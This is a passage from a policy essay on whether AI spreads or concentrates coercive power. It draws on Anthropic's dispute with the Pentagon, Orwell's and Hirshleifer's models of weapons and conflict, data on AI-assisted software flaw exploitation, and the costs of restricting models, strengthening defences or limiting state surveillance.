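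On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's argument that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings for the executive. These cases are some evidence for the prediction, but estimating the odds also requires knowing how many such requests the court refused.

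### Can a state tolerate such a company?

Two widely read commentators thought the dispute was about much more than a contract. Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, started from Amodei's comparison of selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If AI is that powerful, Thompson argued, a company that controls it and sets terms for the army is building a power base that could rival the army. He argued that no government would accept this, so Anthropic must either submit or expect the state to destroy it or remove Amodei. Thompson also objected that voters can remove a president but not Amodei, though his main argument, about power, would apply to a dictatorship too.

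Noah Smith reached the same conclusion by arguing from the state's monopoly on force in *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, published on Noahpinion. If a private militia can defeat a state, that state can no longer make laws or protect anyone. Someone with one nuclear bomb could not defeat the American army, but the army could not stop them from destroying a city. Smith thinks that frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at any given time, may become at least as dangerous as such a bomb, so companies must either accept the state's monopoly or try to overthrow it.

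Both arguments depend on a forecast. Thompson grants that current models "obviously" do not rival the American military. Even if the forecast is right, submission and overthrow are not the only options. States let private firms build tanks and missiles under licence and inspection, and those firms don't rule the country and can still turn down contracts. Smith's own proposal to regulate AI as a weapon would allow something similar.

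Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, agreed with part of the Pentagon's case. In a post that Smith quotes, he wrote that the military probably should not accept such limits and that companies should not try to set them. But the Pentagon had accepted them, and Ball argued that if it changed its mind, it could have cancelled the contract and explained why. He thought that every firm in America would conclude from the threat to Anthropic's other business that it had to accept the government's terms or lose everything. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief that Ball joined on Anthropic's side, so he is not a neutral observer.

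Canceling the contract would have solved the Pentagon's immediate problem, since Hegseth had told Anthropic that there were many other vendors. But it would not have addressed Thompson's concern about what a company might do with powerful AI, whether or not the army is its customer. Ball instead fears government ownership of AI. Speaking to Mounk in *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, Ball compared it to the government owning every bank, with officials able to see and control whatever people spend. Ball would keep AI in private hands, with light regulation.

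A simpler objection to treating Anthropic as a rival to the state is that a company does not claim a right to use force by refusing to supply a weapon for some purpose. Anthropic gave no orders to soldiers, and Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. On Weber's definition, the state still held its monopoly on violence after the refusal.

A refusal can still become coercive if the state has no substitute and the supplier exploits that to make demands. Michael's account of calls in real time, if accurate, describes a step toward such coercion. But Anthropic could not have enforced that arrangement on models it had already delivered, and its offer to help the Pentagon leave seems inconsistent with an attempt to coerce it.

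### Who could coerce whom

The state had most of the coercive power in this dispute. Anthropic could only refuse and go to court, while the state could exclude it from military systems and frighten its other customers. Trump also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the changeover. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

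The Pentagon still depended on Anthropic. It gave itself up to six months to remove Claude and required the company to keep serving it during that time. In April, according to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Anthropic's newer Mythos model. It was easier for the government to punish Anthropic than to do without it, and the government never made the company drop its two limits.

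Courts mattered as much as either side's strength. They removed the wider bans but let one designation stand. In Bot Mutiny's account, the dissenting appeals judge, Karen Henderson, warned that Anthropic's replacement must also accept the government's demands or risk the same designation. Forethought had recommended contract terms as one protection against leaders who want AI to obey only them. If a government can treat such terms as a security threat, those terms protect the public only as far as courts are willing to enforce them.

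## Whether AI spreads coercive power or concentrates it

Cheap drones have helped rebels take ground from weak armies, while more advanced AI might let a few people control a state without relying on soldiers who could refuse orders. George Orwell's *You and the Atom Bomb* (1945) argues that ages in which the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make tend towards despotism, while ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple.

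Orwell called muskets and rifles democratic weapons, and tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical ones. He counted five states able to wage war on a grand scale in 1939, and only three in 1945. He made two qualifications that matter for AI. A simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it", and its spread may be unwelcome. Orwell thought that if the bomb had been as easy to make as a bicycle, it might have ended the centralised police state or plunged the world back into barbarism.

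George Orwell complained that hardly anyone was asking how difficult atomic bombs were to manufacture. Training a frontier AI model takes computing power that only large firms and states can afford, but copying a finished model costs almost nothing. Unlike someone with the plans for a bomb, who still needs uranium, someone who downloads an open-weight model has the model itself. They still need a drone, or access to somebody's network, before they can hurt anyone with it.

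### The case for diffusion

Fishman (2026), in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, argues that cheap models are good enough for terrorists. Fishman once led Facebook's work against terrorist groups and now helps run a firm that sells safety services to AI companies, a commercial interest he declares. Armies hesitate to use autonomous weapons that may hit the wrong target, because a miss wastes an expensive system and causes political damage. A group willing to attack civilians cares less about precision, so it can use models that an army would reject. Open-weight models also run on ordinary devices, where developers can't monitor them.

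Fishman adds that AI raises the lowest level of skill as well as the highest, because it lets people with no engineering background build things. He expects terrorists to carry out attacks with autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons within a few years. But he doubts that simple tools would change much at the front in Ukraine, where both sides use concealment and countermeasures.

Other specialists are more sceptical about how fast terrorists innovate. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will generative AI fundamentally change terrorist threats* (2026) argues that terrorists have usually preferred cheap, reliable and adaptable tools to sophisticated ones. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, criticise the assumption that violent groups almost always outpace the security services. These are good reasons to doubt predictions of exotic attacks, but they are weaker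 objections to Fishman, who argues that AI is itself becoming cheap and easy to adapt. A bigger limitation is that killing from a distance does not give a group territory or followers.

Large countries have long relied on distance to protect their bases and power stations. But in June 2025 Israel used drones launched from inside Iran against Iranian air defences, and Ukraine used drones smuggled into Russia to hit bombers as far away as Siberia. The New Atlantis' *A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State* (2026) argues that if rebels could do the same, fragile states could no longer protect their people and would lose the legitimacy that depends on protection. Companies or warlords might then govern instead, as the Hudson's Bay Company once governed vast territories for the British Empire.

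However, states carried out both operations, and by the essay's own account the Ukrainian one did not change the front line. The operations are good evidence that one state can strike deep inside another, but much weaker evidence that a rebel group could, since it would have to match the planning and intelligence work as well as buy the drones.

### The case for concentration

Fishman accepts that advancing the frontier of AI takes expensive computing systems, mostly owned by states or large firms. He thinks the best models may give their owners military abilities such as coordinating swarms of autonomous drones. These would be tyrannical weapons under Orwell's rule.

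Noah Smith made a similar prediction in *Drones will cause an upheaval of society* (2014), long before he proposed that governments regulate AI as a weapon. In 1400, he wrote, a mounted warrior who had trained all his life could be killed by a farmer with a gun and two weeks' practice. After that, military success depended on motivating large numbers of people, and even Stalin and Mao had to win popular support. Smith argued that once autonomous drones cost less than infantry, whoever owned them could permanently ignore public opinion. He compared such a society to countries that live on oil, whose governments depend little on their people's labour.

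In a follow-up, *The future of war is the future of society* (Asia Times, 2025), Smith wrote that the war in Ukraine had "utterly vindicated" this prediction. The war supports about half of it. Michael Kofman, an analyst Smith quotes, says drones cause most daily casualties there. But people still fly the drones, and Kofman reports that Ukraine's losses have shifted from infantry towards drone operators and supply troops. Smith's argument about despotism depends on armies being able to do without people, which the war has not shown.

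The follow-up contains a better reason to expect concentration. Smith suggests that the only way to win some future wars may be to make more drones than the enemy. A single drone is cheap, like a musket, but making a few million requires an industrial economy. Smith thinks China may be the only country that has mastered the whole supply chain. Myanmar's resistance already depends on Chinese parts.

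Defences could also get cheaper. Smith expects fast guns, and later lasers, to shoot drones down at very low cost, which would be the "answer" Orwell had in mind. He says he does not know whether attack or defence will have the advantage.

### How an advantage becomes control

Orwell's rule is about the price of weapons. The economist Jack Hirshleifer added a second quantity, decisiveness, which is how strongly an advantage in resources affects the outcome. Suppose a state has r times an armed group's effective resources, meaning people, money and weapons adjusted for how well each side uses them. *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (Hirshleifer 1995) models the group's share of whatever the two are fighting over as 1/(1 + rᵐ), where m is decisiveness. Doubling one side's resources doubles the ratio of its share to the other side's when m is 1, quadruples it when m is 2, and raises it by only about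 41 per cent when m is 0.5.

| State's advantage (r) | Group's share, m = 0.5 | Group's share, m = 1 | Group's share, m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% | 9% | 1% |
| 5 | 31% | 17% | 4% |
| 2 | 41% | 33% | 20% |

If AI makes the group five times as effective and does nothing for the state, r falls from 10 to 2 and the group's share rises at every level of decisiveness, m. But AI could also raise m. Weak forces survive by hiding in forests and crowds, and AI that finds them from sensor data would let a stronger army defeat them. If m doubles from 1 to 2 as r falls from 10 to 2, the group's share still rises, from 9 to 20 per cent. If AI makes the group only twice as effective, so that r falls to 5, the same rise in m cuts its share to 4 per cent.

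The state can adopt AI too. If both sides become five times as effective, r stays at 10, and a rise in m from 1 to 2 takes the group from 9 per cent to 1 per cent. The effect of AI therefore depends on how much more it helps the group than it helps the state, and an account of what terrorists could do with AI covers only half of that comparison.

Nobody has measured m for forces equipped with AI, and it probably differs between kinds of fighting. Better sensors might make open battle more decisive but make little difference to defending a long pipeline.

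Hirshleifer used his model to ask when armed rivals can coexist with nobody above them. He called this anarchy and insisted that it is not chaos. A later version of the essay (2009) gives struggles between nations and gang warfare in Prohibition-era Chicago as examples. Anarchy lasts only if two conditions hold:

- Decisiveness is low enough that extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns.
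- Incomes stay above the minimum that the rivals need to survive.

Otherwise it dissolves into formless disorder, which Hirshleifer called "amorphy", or into something more organised, such as a hierarchy. If AI raises decisiveness, a world of many AI-armed groups may therefore give way to one with a few strong groups. This result assumes that each group acts as one, though. *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production* (Hausken, 2006) accounted for the difficulty of getting a group's members to act together, and found that coexistence could be stable even with m above one.

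The formula also leaves out legitimacy. A group with a 20 per cent share might be raiding the whole country or governing a fifth of it, and it is a rival authority only if it governs. Legitimacy can change r, because people who accept a government pay its taxes, join its army and report its enemies. The formula also assumes that both sides want to fight, but some of Colombia's politicians had reasons to leave the paramilitaries alone.

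### Cyber tools as a test case

Attackers and defenders can use the same cyber abilities, and several organisations measure how quickly those abilities spread. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports that the most capable models in its cyber tests have consistently been closed ones, which only their developers can run and change. It puts two leading open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, gives a gap of six to seven months in October 2026. The two organisations use different tests, so the later figure does not mean that the gap has widened again.

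A few firms therefore have each new ability to themselves for about half a year. How much this delay protects everyone else depends on how many weaknesses defenders repair in the meantime. Defenders are finding more weaknesses than before. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the number of software flaws recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than double the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck says that researchers found most of them with the help of AI.

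VulnCheck also says that the share of recorded flaws (CVEs) that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4 per cent, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *100.000 CVEs*. At that share, the number of exploited flaws still doubles when the total doubles. Attackers would exploit about 670 of the 48,150 flaws that Cornelißen gives for 2025, and about 1,400 of 100,000.

Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of such figures, warns against dividing one count by the other. More organisations can now register flaws, so the number registered rises even if attackers do nothing new. Direct counts of exploited flaws avoid this problem. Google counted 141 in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, which makes the monthly rate about two-thirds higher in 2026 (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*). Google's count is much narrower than VulnCheck's, but both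 suggest that attackers are exploiting more flaws than before. In July a VulnCheck researcher said that AI was still helping the people who look for flaws more than those who exploit them (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*).

Finding a software flaw protects users only after they install a fix, and fixes lag behind discoveries. Google's researchers attribute the increase in exploitation mainly to the rapid use of high-risk flaws, rather than to a large number of previously unknown ones. Epoch AI reported in October that an open-weight model could exploit flaws in the Firefox browser after the developers had published fixes but before users received them. Large software companies can use AI to find and repair flaws in their own software, while a small hospital has to wait for its suppliers and then find time to update. AI may be widening the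 gap between well-defended and badly defended organisations more than it is moving power from states to armed groups.

None of these attackers gained territory. A software flaw loses most of its value once users have installed the fix, so an attacker has to keep finding new ones to maintain its hold over a victim. Many actors can do harm but few can turn it into lasting control, which looks like low decisiveness in Hirshleifer's terms.

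### How diffusion can lead to concentration

Widespread harm could still concentrate power if governments responded by watching everyone. Samuel Hammond's *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) illustrates this with cheap glasses that see through walls and clothes. People could give up their expectations of privacy or shield their homes and bodies, or the state could ban the glasses and inspect everyone's eyewear. Trusting people not to use them would fail, because each person gains by wearing them whatever others do. Hammond argues that most people would not misuse AI, but that a dangerous few can determine the rules everyone lives under. If attacks spread faster than defences, states become more likely to resort to bans and inspections.

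Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) later applied the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*. They define AGI as AI that performs at least as well as the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks. They borrow Acemoglu and Robinson's concept of a "narrow corridor", in which freedom survives only while state and society are roughly equal in strength. If AGI spreads to private groups faster than to governments, it could produce an "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to keep order. If it mainly improves the state's ability to watch and control people, it could produce a "despotic Leviathan".

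The cyber figures give some support to the first step in this argument, that AI spreads the ability to do harm. The second step, that this harm leads to a loss of state authority, is less certain. Hammond's main example is the attacks of September 2001, but they were followed by a surge of national solidarity and made the American government stronger. Attacks that a government repeatedly fails to stop might have the opposite effect, but the governments that best fit that description, in the Sahel, were weak before the drones arrived.

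There is better evidence that a rich state responds with surveillance. After the September 11 attacks, the United States passed the Patriot Act and paid for new monitoring technology. Hammond calls this an overreaction. He notes that the measures outlasted the fear and that the government has repurposed some of them for domestic threats. Cheaper monitoring has also helped states grow before. Hammond cites a study by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso, which found that the American federal bureaucracy grew in the nineteenth century as railways and telegraphs let politicians supervise distant officials. AI could make it cheaper to monitor citizens too. Bullock and colleagues suggest that a model could watch security cameras continuously, whereas police now review the footage after someone reports a crime.

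Poorer states may not be able to do this. Myanmar's army and Mali's government fought back mainly with jammers, drones and airstrikes. The New Atlantis essay therefore predicts that fragile states will lose control of territory while strong ones become police states.

A state must also act on the information it gathers. Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department whose AI model identified fake firms. Inspectors confirmed the findings, but the department followed up slowly and inconsistently. Automated enforcement could remove such delays, but it could also remove the discretion that makes many laws bearable. For example, Tesla's driving software copied the human habit of rolling slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. The American regulator had Tesla recall the software, though police rarely enforce that rule so strictly against people.

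Governments can also become despotic when force has not spread. Hammond writes that China expanded its internet surveillance after watching uprisings in Egypt and Tunisia, so a threat seen only abroad was enough to prompt the expansion. Keeping AI away from armed groups would not prevent this kind of reaction.

In the third part of his series, Hammond forecasts that if the United States adapts too slowly, private companies will gradually take over security and regulation, until by the 2040s walled cities guard themselves and the federal government has lost control of large areas. Elsewhere in the series he argues that competing jurisdictions tend to merge or conquer one another, which suggests that such a patchwork would not last. His assumption that the gap between open and proprietary models will have widened by 2028–2031 already looks doubtful, because AISI found that it had narrowed on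 cyber tasks. If that continues, dangerous abilities will spread sooner than he expected.

### What the proposed responses would cost

Governments could restrict access to the strongest models, which would keep new abilities away from criminals for a while. The main drawback is that only a few companies and officials would then have those abilities, a condition that would make an AI-enabled coup easier. The restriction would also work only until someone released a comparable open-weight model, which nobody could recall. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026) reports that one leading Chinese open-weight model refused none of the offensive cyber tasks that evaluators gave it.

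Banning open-weight models altogether would take away benefits. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* lists privacy, lower costs and freedom from a provider that might change or shut down the model. That freedom matters to governments too, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed. Fishman would instead punish people who deliberately adapt models for violence, and would have companies that host open models watch for abuse. He admits that this cannot stop terrorists who run models on their own machines.

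Stronger defences avoid much of this problem because they protect people without restricting who may use AI. Fishman recommends electronic countermeasures and physical barriers at likely targets, and Hammond thinks faster progress on defensive AI may be the best hope of avoiding an inspecting state. The main drawback is the cost, which falls hardest on those with many sites to protect or few staff to install updates. Defences can also become intrusive. Hammond warns that if ordinary places need constant protection, more of them will operate like airports.

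Restrictions and defences work best together. A six-month delay does little by itself, but it is long enough to repair many important systems if their owners get early access to the strongest models. Only a few defenders would get early access and the rest would still be exposed, so who is chosen matters almost as much as the length of the delay.

Legal limits on the state's use of AI address the risk of despotism directly. Bullock and colleagues recommend human oversight of automated decisions, systems that outsiders can inspect, and technologies that let officials analyse data without seeing everyone's records. The main drawback is that police may miss some real threats. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI will strengthen counterterrorism, often at substantial risk to civil liberties, so limits strict enough to protect those liberties would sacrifice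 some of that benefit.

Such limits could also push surveillance into private hands. Hammond points out that constitutional protections bind the American government much more tightly than they bind employers or landlords, so a law that covered only officials would still let the state buy data it may not collect itself. Legislators would need to cover purchased data too, preferably before a major attack, because attacks can lead legislatures to expand surveillance quickly, as Congress did when it passed the Patriot Act less than two months after the September 11 attacks.
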